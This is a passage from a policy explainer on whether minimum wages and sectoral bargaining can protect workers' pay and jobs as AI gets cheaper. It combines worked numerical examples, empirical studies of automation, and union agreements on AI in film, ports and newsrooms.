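The sudden loss of every job at $22 comes from assuming that AI can do all of the firm's work equally well. In practice, AI may need little supervision to draft a routine letter and a great deal to handle an angry client. Suppose the firm has a fixed 180 positions, and the effective cost of AI ranges evenly across them from $10 to $28 an hour. The firm keeps people in the positions where AI costs most. Without a wage floor, it again employs 60 people at $16 an hour, in the positions where AI would cost $22 or more.

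| Wage floor | Workers if AI costs $22 in every position | Workers if AI costs $10 to $28 |
|---|---|---|
| None (wage is $16) | 60 | 60 |
| $18 | 80 | 80 |
| $19 | 90 | 90 |
| $20 | 100 | 80 |
| $21 | 110 | 70 |
| $23 | 0 | 50 |
| $25 | 0 | 30 |
| $28 | 0 | 0 |

Employment now peaks at 90 instead of nearly 120, and it peaks at a lower floor. Above $19, each extra dollar eliminates ten jobs. A government that set the floor slightly too high would do limited damage and could see the job losses in time to stop raising it. But this gradual decline would not protect workers from a large fall in the cost of AI. If AI became $7 an hour cheaper in every position, a $20 floor would leave ten people employed. Without a floor, about 37 would still have jobs, at less than $14 an hour.

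The safe wage floor also varies between firms. A company that can spread the cost of setting up AI over thousands of jobs has a lower c than a small one, so a floor that is safe at an independent café might be too high for a chain. California's $20 fast-food minimum covers only large chains, which are the restaurants best able to spread that cost.

### Do minimum wages slow automation or speed it up?

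In *Monopsony and Automation*, José Azar, Marina Chugunova, Klaus Keller and Sampsa Samila argue more generally that a wage floor can reduce automation. The firm in their model ranks its tasks by how much better people are at them than machines, and automates those where a machine is cheaper. As in the running example, a floor lowers the cost of hiring one more worker, so the firm keeps more tasks for people.

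This result doesn't hold if the firm has already automated everything the technology can do and would automate more if it could, because a small reduction in the cost of hiring then changes nothing. The argument is also still an untested prediction of the model. The paper tested whether robots did more harm in concentrated markets, but not whether minimum wages kept robots out.

A wage floor might also slow automation by making machines more expensive to run. Aaronson and Phelan, whose study appears below, cite Downey's argument that technology that replaces middle-skilled workers often needs low-paid people to operate it. AI whose output needs checking is a possible example. Suppose an hour's work done by AI requires $16 of software and 18 minutes of a minimum-wage worker's time. At a $20 floor, the AI costs $22 in total. Because that cost rises with the floor, AI becomes cheaper than a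 minimum-wage worker only when the floor passes about $22.86.

Most of the evidence shows that minimum wages speed up automation. The best American study is *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots* (Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues, 2026). It used census and import records from 1992 to 2021 to compare similar manufacturers on opposite sides of state borders, where local economies are much the same but minimum wages differ. A 10 per cent higher minimum wage raised robot adoption by about 8 per cent of its average rate.

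Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs*, reports that the sample contained about 240,000 single-site firms. The researchers counted a firm as an adopter when it began importing robots from Japan, Germany or Switzerland. The border comparison gave 8.4 per cent, and the result held after they accounted for firms' size, age and industry.

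An 8 per cent increase in a rare event is small in absolute terms. If one firm in a hundred would have adopted robots anyway, a 10 per cent higher minimum wage would raise that to 1.08. The import records may also omit robots that firms bought from American dealers, and the sample excludes companies with several plants. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not measure what happened to employment. One of them, Robert Seamans, said in NYU Stern's *Minimum Wage Hikes Accelerate the Robot Revolution* that the finding did not mean that minimum wages were harmful in themselves, and argued for retraining alongside them.

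Studies from other countries point the same way. In *Labor Costs and the Adoption of Robots in China*, Fan, Hu and Tang compared neighbouring cities on either side of provincial borders. They found that minimum wages had a negligible effect on robot adoption between 2004 and 2007, but that between 2008 and 2012 a 10 per cent increase in the minimum wage raised the chance that a firm adopted robots by 0.11 percentage points.

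The rest of the foreign evidence is thinner. In *Robot Adoption at German Plants*, Deng, Plümpe and Stegmaier (2023) found that factories that had to raise pay when Germany introduced a national minimum wage in 2015 were more likely to adopt robots afterward. They call this evidence suggestive, and it is a correlation based on a small number of adopters. According to Lichtenberg, medium-sized and large firms in Turkey used more robots after the minimum wage rose by a third in 2016.

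### What happened to the jobs?

Other researchers have looked at which jobs disappear after a minimum wage rises, and inferred automation from the pattern. In *People Versus Machines*, Lordan and Neumark (2017) used data from 1980 to 2015 on Americans with no more than a high-school education. They called a job automatable if it was in the top third for routine work, meaning work that follows a predictable sequence. Raising the minimum wage by $1, in 2015 prices, reduced the automatable share of these workers' jobs by 0.43 percentage points. In manufacturing, the share fell by 0.99 points, and it fell most among older workers.

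The share of routine jobs can fall without total employment falling, because other jobs may grow. Aaronson and Phelan (2020), in *The Evolution of Technological Substitution in Low-Wage Labor Markets*, looked at both kinds of job. Between 2010 and 2018, a 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage reduced employment over two years by 2.2 per cent in low-paid occupations whose work was one standard deviation more routine than average, such as hotel desk clerks. Employment grew by 2.4 per cent in occupations that relied on dealing with people one standard deviation more than average, such as childcare.

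Aaronson and Phelan suggest how one restaurant could show both effects. If it replaces cashiers with ordering kiosks, it frees space behind the counter, serves people faster and may hire more cooks. Some of the new jobs could be temporary, such as helping customers who have never used a kiosk.

*Wage Shocks and the Technological Substitution of Low-Wage Jobs* (2017), the same researchers' study of the previous decade, found that growth in other low-paid work largely made up for the lost routine jobs. Their later work suggests that this was no longer fully true after the financial crisis. The effect on routine jobs also grew, from 0.8 per cent in 1999–2009 to 2.2 per cent. This increase is less certain than it looks, because employment was already changing before some of the minimum wage rises. Adjusting for that gives figures of 1.2 and 2.2 per cent, and the second is no longer statistically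 distinguishable from zero. The effects were also smaller in data on metropolitan areas than in data on whole states.

Freeman (2020) reports, in the summary of a study covering 2001 to 2012, that firms in China that installed robots took on more workers. The same study estimated that one robot did the work of about 15 people. Both can be true if firms with robots expand, perhaps by taking business from rivals without them. The growth of a firm that automates is therefore a poor guide to employment across its industry.

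Minimum wages may even encourage firms to invent new machines. Amrita Nain and Yan Wang studied American minimum-wage increases between 1987 and 2017 and described the results in a brief for the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes minimum wages. They found that companies in states with larger increases applied for more patents that mentioned automation in the following two years, while the number of other patent applications did not change. The response came from small manufacturing and information firms and from industries with many minimum-wage workers.

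Two years is a short time to invent something, so some of these firms may have been patenting ideas they already had. If the effect is real, it matters beyond the state that raised its minimum wage, because an invention lowers the cost of automation for employers everywhere, including those in places with little or no wage floor.

Economists do not yet seem to have measured how minimum wages affect AI adoption. The closest evidence comes from *Minimum Wage Hikes and Technology Adoption*, Dai and Qiu's study of information technology spending at American workplaces. After a large increase in a state's minimum wage, affected workplaces added between $10,328 and $66,808 a year to their technology budgets over three years. Employment fell slightly on average, and by more where employers had more reason to automate. Technology budgets cover much besides automation, such as scheduling software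 that helps managers get more from the same staff. Still, software is more like AI than industrial robots are, and the result suggests that the response to minimum wages extends beyond factories.

### Can both be right?

In the running example, raising the wage floor can slow or speed up automation, depending on where the floor starts. When AI costs $22, raising the floor from $20 to $21.50 cuts AI use from 80 worker-equivalents to 65. Raising it further to $23 increases AI use to 180. A study that averaged over many firms would combine decreases at some with increases at others, and the increases can be much larger.

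Most of these studies are also poorly suited to finding the falls, because they record only whether a firm adopts robots. The firm in the example would count as an adopter both with no floor and with a $20 floor, even though the floor cut its use of AI by a third. A floor stops this firm from adopting AI altogether only in a narrow range of cases. If AI cost $28, for instance, the firm would use some without a floor and none with a $22 floor.

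That only partly rescues the monopsony argument. Yeh and colleagues found that the average American factory paid workers only 65 cents per dollar of marginal revenue product, so a wage floor might be expected to reduce automation in manufacturing. Instead, robot adoption there rose with the minimum wage. Perhaps plants that pay close to the minimum have less power over wages than the average plant, or perhaps robots already cost less than the minimum wage for much of their work. Either way, a government can't assume that a higher floor will usually reduce automation.

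Even the link between employer power and automation, on which the argument rests, is unsettled. Michael Rubens studied Illinois coal mines in the late nineteenth century, when coal-cutting machines arrived in an industry with few employers. In one version of his paper, more employer power would have led to much more mechanisation, because owners could keep more of the gains from their investment. In another version, *Oligopsony Power and Factor-Biased Technology Adoption*, employers' power over skilled miners reduced the use of the machines, because the machines saved mainly on skilled labour, which owners could already get cheaply. Monopsony power also discourages automation in Balmaceda's model, described earlier.

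A better test would split the border comparisons by how much power local employers have. Azar, Huet-Vaughn and colleagues did this for employment in the retail study described earlier, *Minimum Wage Employment Effects and Labor Market Concentration*, and found that job losses turned into gains in the most concentrated markets. If wage floors reduce automation under monopsony, their effect on firms' use of robots or AI should also reverse in those markets. Until someone runs that test, the evidence suggests that minimum wages modestly encourage automation on average. The opposite effect is plausible for some employers but unproven.

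### Which workers would a floor reach?

A minimum wage doesn't help workers who earn far more than it, and many of the workers most exposed to AI do. The exposed workers in Edlich and Slok's study earned about $72,000 a year, or roughly $35 an hour for full-time work. If AI lowered their pay by $10 an hour, most would still earn well above any American minimum wage. In the American ratings of which jobs AI can learn, exposure was lowest among the bottom tenth of earners, whom minimum wages help most.

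Aaronson and Phelan found effects between 2010 and 2018 only in occupations that paid less than 1.5 times the minimum wage. At the American federal minimum of $7.25, that range ends just below $11 an hour, but it extends much further where the minimum is high. Britain aims to keep its main minimum at two-thirds of median earnings, and the government asked the Low Pay Commission (2026), which advises it on the rate, what would justify going higher. Since 1.5 times two-thirds of the median is the median itself, a British minimum at that level could affect jobs paying up to the median if the American pattern held.

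The Low Pay Commission recommended a rate of £13.21 for April 2027. If that rate meets its target, median hourly pay would be nearly £20. Clerical jobs near the bottom of the office pay scale may fall within that range, but most professional jobs pay more. A single national minimum high enough to protect a £40-an-hour analyst would eliminate most other jobs. Protecting such workers would require different floors for different occupations, which sectoral agreements can set.

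A wage floor well below current pay still limits how far pay can fall. But if AI could do the job for $12 an hour, employers would replace the worker rather than pay a $15 floor.

The floor would also lead firms to automate more. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, falling pay makes further automation less attractive. The model draws on research by David Blanchflower and Andrew Oswald, who found in more than a dozen countries that pay is lower where unemployment is higher. A binding floor prevents that fall in pay. But falling pay discourages automation by making workers poorer, so a policy meant to protect their pay has to give up some of that restraint on automation.

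### What happens as AI gets cheaper?

As automation gets cheaper, minimum wages might lead to more job losses. Aaronson raised this possibility in a blog post on the first study with Phelan, partly because customers were becoming more accepting of new technology. Aaronson and Phelan's later estimates, though uncertain, moved in that direction. The price of information technology fell by more than 20 per cent between 2010 and 2018. The Chinese results show no response to minimum wages before 2008 and a clear one after, which is consistent with this possibility, although much else changed in China over those years.

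The price of AI software is a poor guide to how high a wage floor can go, because c also includes the cost of supervising the AI and correcting its errors. Suppose the firm spends $4 of the $22 on software and $18 on people who check its work. If the price of the software halves, c falls only to $20. If the AI instead becomes reliable enough for the firm to halve its spending on checking, c falls to $13. Improvements in reliability could therefore lower the limit on wage floors far more than price cuts do. They are also harder for a government to see, since firms publish little about what they spend on checking.

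A floor that is safe today may not be safe for long. If c falls by 10 per cent a year from $22, it drops below a $20 floor within the first year. A lower floor lasts longer and can still help. A $16 floor has no effect at first, because the firm already pays that wage. After three years, when AI costs about $16.04, the floor still keeps 60 people employed at $16. Without it, the firm would by then employ about 30 people at $13. Soon afterward AI becomes cheaper than $16, and all 60 lose their jobs unless the government lowers the floor.

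Lowering the floor later might not bring the jobs back. Suppose $5 of the $22 covers the cost of setting up the AI, spread over the hours the firm expects to use it. Before the firm automates, a worker has to cost less than $22 an hour to keep the job. Once the firm has paid for the set-up, running the AI costs only $17 an hour, so a worker has to cost less than that to win the job back. Some workers could therefore lose their jobs for good if the floor is set $1 too high, whereas a floor set $1 too low costs them $1 an hour until the next review.

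## What can sectoral bargaining add to a legal minimum?

A single legal minimum cannot protect both a café worker on $15 an hour and an analyst on $40. Sectoral bargaining can give each of them a suitable floor, because unions and employers negotiate pay for a whole industry or occupation instead of one firm. They can also negotiate terms other than pay, such as when an employer may use AI.

### One agreement, many floors

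Suppose a union of office workers and an association of accountancy firms negotiate an agreement. They decide which firms and jobs it will cover, sort the jobs into grades and set a minimum rate for each grade. A new clerk might get at least $20 an hour, a clerk with five years' experience $26 and a qualified accountant $38.

At first the agreement binds only the firms in the association. A firm that stayed out could pay its clerks $17 and undercut the others, so many governments can order the agreement extended to employers who did not sign it. The labour minister usually issues the order, often after checking that the signatories already employ a large share of the industry's workers. Extension is the main reason agreements can cover far more people than belong to unions. In France, only about one employee in ten belongs to a union, but agreements cover nearly all employees. Coverage in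 Europe ranges from just under half of workers in Germany to almost all in Belgium and Italy, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers need sectoral bargaining now more than ever*.

Firms can pay more than the agreed rates. *Facts and Fantasies about Wage Setting and Collective Bargaining* (2022), by Manudeep Bhuller, Karl Ove Moene, Magne Mogstad and Ola Vestad, describes different national systems, many of which bargain at two levels. In Norway, managers and union representatives at each firm negotiate additions to the industry agreement after it is settled. Some agreements also let a struggling firm pay less. Since 2004 German metalworking firms have been able to depart from the standard terms, with the union's consent, to protect jobs or stay competitive.

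American unions mostly bargain with one employer at a time. As the Economic Policy Institute's *Sectoral bargaining FAQ* explains, federal law treats a single worksite as the normal unit, and a union can ask several employers to negotiate together but cannot force them to. Where employers agree, one agreement can cover many workplaces. A May 2026 agreement in New York covers nearly 30,000 workers at 250 hotels.

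A wage board is a public body, usually with worker and employer members, that sets or recommends minimum pay for a sector. It can cover an industry with few union members, but the workers seldom choose their representatives or vote on the result, and politicians often make the final decision. Colorado's board for home and personal care workers recommended $25 an hour, but the legislature adopted $17. Minnesota's nursing home board can issue rules itself. It set hourly minimums of $19 for 2026 and $20.50 for 2027, though these were still awaiting federal approval in mid-2026.

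### What can separate floors achieve?

No single minimum suited both of the monopsonists described earlier, and the best one recovered only $62.50 of the $312.50 an hour that their monopsony power cost. If the firms are in different industries, two sectoral agreements could recover the full $312.50 by setting minimums of $25 for the more productive firm and $17.50 for the other. If they are in the same industry, a sectoral agreement has the same problem as a national minimum.

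Separate floors can also help workers in the middle of the pay distribution. Arindrajit Dube's *Using Wage Boards to Raise Pay* (2019) argues that wage boards can do this because they can set rates for skilled jobs that pay far more than any realistic minimum wage.

A common floor also stops a firm from gaining an advantage by cutting pay first. Suppose wages are 30 per cent of a firm's costs and its union wins a 10 per cent raise. The firm's costs rise by 3 per cent. If rivals still pay the old wage, the firm loses customers to them and the union loses members. If every firm gives the same raise, they can all raise prices and lose far fewer customers.

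Sectoral bargaining works only if the agreement covers the firms that compete with each other. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth points to American carmaking, where the Midwest has lost more than 200,000 jobs since 2000 while the South, where unions are weaker and wages lower, has gained more than 60,000. An agreement that covered only Michigan might have sped up that move.

A sectoral pay agreement doesn't remove the advantage of automating first. If every firm must pay clerks $23 an hour and AI can do the work for $22, a firm can no longer undercut its rivals by paying clerks less, but it can by replacing them. The cost of AI therefore limits negotiated wage floors as well as legal ones. The advantage of a sectoral agreement over a legal minimum is that negotiators can set separate floors for jobs where AI is cheap and jobs where it is expensive.

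### What happens to wages, inequality and employment?

Simon Jäger, Suresh Naidu and Benjamin Schoefer compared rich countries in *Collective Bargaining, Unions, and the Wage Structure* (2024) and found that wage inequality is lower where collective agreements cover more workers. Countries with high coverage also differ in their schools, taxes and politics, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in inequality is due to bargaining.

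*Wage Flexibility under Sectoral Bargaining* (David Card and Ana Rute Cardoso, 2022) measures the effect of agreements on pay more directly, by linking Portuguese workers' records to the wage floors that applied to them. The typical worker earned about 20 per cent more than the floor, and the margin was larger at more productive firms. When negotiators raised a floor, the average worker's pay rose by only about half that percentage, because employers let the margin shrink. If a $20 floor rose by 10 per cent to $22, a worker on $24 would get about 5 per cent more, or $25.20.

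The margin gives firms flexibility, but it also limits what the agreement protects. If AI weakens that worker's position, the employer can lower pay from $24 to $20 without breaking the agreement. Raising the floor to $24 would prevent this, but firms would lose that flexibility.

Pedro Martins's *30,000 Minimum Wages* (2021), named for the number of separate wage floors in Portugal, examines how extensions affect employment there. After an extension, workers who kept their jobs earned more, but employment and total wages in the sector fell by about 2 per cent. The losses were about a quarter larger in small firms and came from reduced hiring. Work by independent contractors, whom the agreements do not cover, rose by more than 1 per cent. Jeremy Magruder found larger losses in South Africa, where industry agreements reduced employment by 8 to 13 per cent, mostly at small firms.

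These losses suggest that the agreements set floors too high for some employers. Large firms tend to dominate the employer associations that negotiate, and they may not mind a rate that their smaller rivals can't afford. The fall in hiring is especially worrying in jobs exposed to AI, where American firms have already cut back on hiring young people.

Uniform rates also work badly where productivity varies between regions. In *Wage Equalization and Regional Misallocation* (2021), Tito Boeri, Andrea Ichino, Enrico Moretti and Johanna Posch compared Italy and Germany, which each have a richer and a poorer half. Italian agreements set national rates with little room for local adjustment, while German agreements have become more flexible. Pay hardly varies with productivity across Italian provinces, and more people are out of work in the less productive ones. The link between low productivity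 and joblessness is much weaker in Germany. Boeri and his co-authors estimate that adopting the German system would raise Italian employment by about 11 per cent and total earnings by about 7.5 per cent.

Those two figures come from a model and depend on how freely people and firms would move. The basic comparison is still convincing, but Germany also has sectoral bargaining, so it is a stronger case against national rates with no exceptions than against sectoral bargaining. *Negotiating Our Way Up* (2019), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), found that countries where negotiators in different industries coordinate their pay demands had higher employment than countries where each firm bargains alone. This is also a comparison between countries, but it makes it hard to argue that sectoral bargaining always reduces employment.

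### Why a deal on pay alone leaves the firm free to automate

Most pay agreements fix the wage and leave the employer to decide how many people to employ. Economists call this the right-to-manage model. Ian McDonald and Robert Solow showed in *Wage Bargaining and Employment* (1981) that both sides could usually do better by negotiating pay and employment together.

The firm in the previous section, which has 180 positions that AI could fill for $10 to $28 an hour each, shows why. If a union wins $23 an hour, the firm keeps people in only 50 of them. But automating the 51st costs almost $23 an hour, and someone would gladly do that job for much less.

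Suppose the two sides agree instead on 90 jobs at $22. The table compares the results if the people with the worst alternatives get the jobs.

| Agreement | Workers employed | Firm's saving compared with using AI everywhere, per hour | Total worker rent, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $23, firm chooses staffing | 50 | $125 | $525 |
| $22 and 90 jobs | 90 | $135 | $675 |
| $22, firm chooses staffing | 60 | $180 | $540 |

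Both sides prefer 90 jobs at $22 to 50 jobs at $23. The union needs the number of jobs in writing because, once pay is $22, the firm would save another $45 an hour by automating 30 of the 90 positions (bottom row).

The deal also becomes expensive if AI improves. If AI gets $7 an hour cheaper in every position, the 90 workers would cost $495 an hour more than AI. The firm would want to end the agreement as soon as it could, and a new competitor without such an agreement would have a large advantage. Extending the agreement could bind that competitor too, but not a competitor in another country.

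Workers can also negotiate over whether employers may use AI at all. In the earlier bargaining example, AI at $20 an hour cut the wage under the Nash formula from $25 to $17, and a wage floor could restore only $3 of the $8 lost. If the employer needed the union's consent to use AI, the employer's outside option would be worth nothing again and the wage would return to $25. The drawback is that AI stays unused even where it would save a lot of money, unless the union consents in return for higher pay, retraining or a guarantee of no layoffs.

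### What have unions won in Hollywood?

After American film and television writers went on strike in 2023, the studios agreed to minimum numbers of writers for most series, starting at three for a season of up to six episodes and rising to six for a season of 13 or more. They also agreed not to make writers use AI, to tell writers when material they receive came from AI, and not to treat AI output as source material. The last commitment prevents a studio from using an AI draft to reduce a writer's credit, on which later payments depend.

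The 2026 contract keeps these terms. According to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*, a studio that licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system must now notify the union. The union can ask to discuss payment, but the studio doesn't have to agree to pay. The rule that a production must keep two writers besides the person running the show now covers more cable and streaming series. Most minimum rates rise by about 11 per cent over four years.

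The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the contract summary fairly light on AI. Staffing rules apply only to shows that get made. The union attributes part of the strain on its health fund to job losses caused by the industry's contraction.

Actors face more direct replacement, by "synthetic" performers that AI generates without copying any particular person. Before the 2026 talks, their union, SAG-AFTRA, was expected to ask studios that used a synthetic performer to pay what a human actor would have earned into a fund. People called this the "Tilly Tax", after the AI character Tilly Norwood. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the studios would not consider it.

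Both sides cared about the payment because it would prevent a synthetic from ever being cheaper than an actor, however cheap the technology became. If an actor costs $10,000 for a role and a synthetic costs $4,000, a $10,000 payment would raise the cost of the synthetic to $14,000.

The contract instead commits studios not to use a synthetic in a role that an actor could play unless the synthetic brings "significant additional value". A producer must notify the union and bargain with it. If they can't agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages that may exceed the actor's pay. In the example, a producer who expects a 50 per cent chance of paying $10,000 in damages faces an average cost of $9,000, still less than the actor's fee. But the union expects the process to take about a month, and that delay could easily cost more than the producer saves.

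The contract does not define "significant additional value", so its strength will depend on the first arbitration cases. Minimum pay rises by 3 per cent a year until mid-2030 (Screen Global Production, *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers*, 2026). A large majority of voters approved the contract, but only about 19 per cent of members voted (Dalton, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, 2026).

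### Ports, newsrooms and German works councils

Dockworkers have the longest record of bargaining over machines. In 1960 the union on the American west coast let employers mechanise cargo handling and use smaller crews. In return, employers paid about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings, and promised not to lay off fully registered dockworkers. This is close to the optimal deal in McDonald and Solow's model, but the guarantee did not cover casual workers.

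Dockworkers on the east and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024. Their six-year contract, which members approved in February 2025, raises base pay by about 62 per cent, keeps a ban on fully automated terminals and protects jobs when employers bring in semi-automated equipment. Few other workers could win such terms, because few can stop so much trade by striking and few employers are so tied to one place.

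Some unions in office work have also won a say in how employers use AI. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) reports that the NewsGuild, which represents journalists, has between 85 and 90 contracts with AI clauses. After the news organisation Politico introduced inaccurate AI tools without consulting the union, staff took the company to arbitration and Politico withdrew the tools. At the video game company ZeniMax, which Microsoft owns, the contract requires AI to support workers instead of replacing them, and managers must negotiate before they introduce new tools.

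German employees have legal rights over technology even without such a contract, if they have elected a works council to represent them at their workplace. An employer needs the council's agreement to install technology that can monitor staff, and since 2021 a council that has to assess AI can bring in an expert at the employer's expense. But in January 2024 a Hamburg court ruled that a council had no say when a company let staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts, because the employer could not use it to monitor them.

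A works council can usually insist on compensation if many people lose their jobs, though it can't forbid an employer to replace workers. Compensation raises the effective cost of AI. A payment of $20,000 per job would add $5 an hour to it, as the switching cost did in the earlier example.

The best American evidence on how common AI clauses are comes from Alexander Hertel-Fernandez's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2026), which surveyed 1,634 union members in early 2025. The survey covered tools that monitor workers or automate management decisions, not AI that replaces people. About 38 per cent said their contract had at least one clause on such tools, and 42 per cent did not know. The most common clause, which 23 per cent reported, only required employers to tell workers before using the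 tools.

Limits on monitoring can protect pay as well as privacy, because they preserve the rent that workers in Fahn and colleagues' model earn when employers can't observe their effort. But union members in the survey were no more likely to report clauses in recent contracts than in older ones. The share reporting one was 51 per cent for contracts from 2021 or earlier and 36 per cent for those from 2024 and 2025. Members with a clause were more likely to feel they had a say over technology, although unions that win such clauses may already be better at involving their members. Nobody seems to have measured whether AI clauses raise pay or save jobs.

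### Do unions slow automation or speed it up?

Unions can encourage or discourage automation. Higher pay makes machines more attractive. But a firm that has bought an expensive machine can't easily undo the purchase, and a union may then demand part of the profit the machine brings. A firm that expects this may not buy the machine. This risk is smaller for AI rented by the month, since the firm can cancel the subscription, so unions may discourage AI less than they discouraged robots.

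American evidence mostly suggests that unions reduce investment. Barry Hirsch's review, *What Do Unions Do for Economic Performance?* (2004), found that unionised companies spent less on equipment and research. *Do Unions Affect Innovation?* (2017), by Daniel Bradley, Incheol Kim and Xuan Tian, compared firms where unions narrowly won or lost a vote. Three years after a union victory, firms had about 9 per cent fewer patents. Fewer patents need not mean less automation, because a firm can automate with technology that someone else invented.

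The European results are more mixed. *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (2019), by Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes, found that workplaces with a council had less digital technology on average. They had more of it where many employees did physically demanding work, perhaps because councils welcome machines that reduce physical strain. *Robots, Digitalization, and Worker Voice* (2021), by Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini, found that European workplaces with employee representatives used more automation. Both studies compare workplaces that differ in other ways, so neither establishes whether representation caused the differences in technology use.

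Setting pay across a sector can also speed up the spread of new technology. Karl Ove Moene and Michael Wallerstein argued in *Pay Inequality* (1997) that a common wage squeezes firms with old equipment and lets firms with new equipment keep more of their profit. If AI raises output at one accountancy firm, a union at that firm would ask for a share of the gain. The firm would give up much less of it under an industry agreement based on average productivity.

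Institutions may affect who is harmed by automation more than they affect its pace. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Wolfgang Dauth and co-authors found that robots did not make German factory workers more likely to lose their jobs, and many moved to different work at the same employer. The loss of factory jobs came entirely from firms hiring fewer young people. Strong protection for existing staff may be one reason, although the study did not test this. That explanation also fits the east German puzzle, since Byambasuren found signs of lower pay only where union coverage was low.

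### How are recent experiments going?

New systems of sectoral bargaining have proved easy to stop. California created a Fast Food Council in 2023, with power to raise the industry's $20 minimum wage each year by inflation or 3.5 per cent, whichever is lower. By mid-2026 the council had never used that power, and it had not met since its chair resigned in June 2025, because the governor had not appointed a new one. The legislature, not the council, set the $20 wage, whose effects on jobs and prices are described earlier.

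New Zealand went further in 2022 with a law that let a union start negotiations for a whole industry or occupation if the union had the support of 1,000 workers or 10 per cent of those affected. A new government repealed the law in December 2023, before any negotiations had produced an agreement.

Britain is starting with adult social care in England. The Employment Rights Act 2025 allows the government to set up a negotiating body for the sector. Ministers set aside £500 million and planned for the first agreement to take effect in 2028. Public money pays for much of this care, so the outcome will depend on the government's budget as well as the bargaining.

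A 2022 European Union directive on minimum wages requires member states where collective agreements cover less than 80 per cent of workers to draw up a plan to increase coverage. It does not require them to reach 80 per cent. Denmark asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the directive. In November 2025 the court struck down two provisions on how governments set legal minimums but kept the rest, including the rule on coverage.

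The only American laws on full sectoral bargaining cover drivers for companies such as Uber and Lyft. In Massachusetts, a union that signs up a quarter of the state's drivers can negotiate for all 70,000 of them, and the App Drivers Union qualified in May 2026. California has passed a similar law for 800,000 drivers. States can do this because federal labour law does not treat these drivers as employees. Most other American boards cover care, farm or domestic workers, who are not the workers most exposed to AI. The drivers are an exception, because self-driving cars may replace them.

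### What did American think tanks propose in autumn 2026?

Three proposals appeared within six weeks. The Roosevelt Institute published the narrowest, Patrick Oakford's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, on 12 November. Federal labour law prevents states from creating their own bargaining systems for most private-sector workers. Oakford wants Congress to lift that ban for negotiations between unions and groups of employers over AI and related technologies. This would address the weakness of pay-only agreements. But if states could set up bargaining over AI and not over pay, unions would find it harder to trade one for the other, and such trades produced the gains in the 90-job example.

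The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition*, by Aurelia Glass, argues that high union membership is sometimes not enough to protect workers when technology changes, and that sectoral bargaining can help. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, research by the Center for American Progress suggests that adding sectoral bargaining to other reforms could more than double the number of Americans with a union contract. Doubling US coverage from today's 11.2 per cent would still leave it at less than half of Germany's.

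The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, by Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders, focuses more on ordinary unions. It supports the PRO Act, a bill that would ban compulsory anti-union meetings and let the government fine employers who break labour law. The institute's earlier *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* also recommended that Congress clarify workers' right to bargain over AI and consider sectoral bargaining.

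All three require action by Congress, which OnLabor, a labour law blog, describes as the place "where labor law reform has gone to die". States can act alone only within limits, but federal law allows them to create boards that set standards by industry, as the Center for Labor and a Just Economy (2025) at Harvard recommends. The Center has also written a model bargaining law that states could pass quickly if the Supreme Court struck down the federal one. MacDonald (2026), a lawyer at a firm that represents employers, argues that industry councils are among the state measures that erode the federal system.

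### Would it be too rigid, and for whom would it work?

Evidence from Portugal and Italy supports the objection that sectoral agreements can be too rigid. AI makes the problem worse because its cost can change a great deal during a four-year contract. Negotiators could allow exemptions for struggling firms, as in Germany, or reopen an agreement when the technology changes. The actors' contract similarly leaves each use of a synthetic performer to be negotiated when it comes up. This is more flexible than a fixed rule, but it requires a union with the staff and money to fight individual cases.

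Agreements can also protect people who have jobs at the expense of those who don't. The west coast dockers' guarantee left out casual workers, and Portuguese firms responded to extensions by hiring less. An agreement that sets a minimum number of entry-level jobs or trainees would do more for young workers than a promise of no layoffs. But graduates without jobs don't vote in union elections, so union leaders have little reason to insist on such a minimum.

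Low union membership is the hardest problem. Unions represent 36 per cent of American workers in education and library jobs, but only 4.4 per cent in computer occupations and 1.1 per cent in finance, according to Axios. Ramamurti, in *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI*, sees this as a reason for sectoral bargaining over AI, since the workers who most need a union are the least likely to have one. A law could give a union the right to negotiate for every bank employee in the country, but the union would not have much bargaining power if almost none of them would strike.

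The Economic Policy Institute, which is sympathetic to unions, makes a similar point in its FAQ. It expects sectoral bargaining to work on a large scale only after many more workers have organised, and it warns that workers who get the agreed pay without joining a union have less reason to pay dues. France has had high coverage with few union members for decades, but only because the state extends agreements almost automatically.

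American unions also disagree about AI itself. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes how electricians, carpenters and plumbers have gained from building data centres. Their unions have fought state limits on construction, while the president of a union for office workers has called on the whole movement to oppose it.

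## Which other policies could restore bargaining power?

Neither a minimum wage nor a pay agreement can keep people in their jobs once AI does the work for less. Other policies change workers' outside option (b), their readiness to leave for another employer (ε) or the effective cost of AI (c). Some add to workers' incomes directly without changing any of the three.

| Policy | What it changes | Main limit |
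|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefits, job guarantee | Raises b | The firm automates once b exceeds c |
| Limits on non-competes, merger control, help with changing jobs | Raises ε, and often b | Other employers can buy the same AI |
| Automation tax | Raises c | Firms give up cheap output |
| Wage subsidy | Adds to income from each hour worked | Employers can cut pay in response |
| Unconditional cash, public share of AI profits | Adds to income from outside work | Does little for pay |

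### Better alternatives to the job

In the earlier bargaining example, a worker with a $15 outside option earned $17 under the Nash formula once AI cost $20. If the outside option rose to $17, the wage would rise to $18.20. If the outside option rose above $20, the worker would want more than AI costs, and the firm would automate the job.

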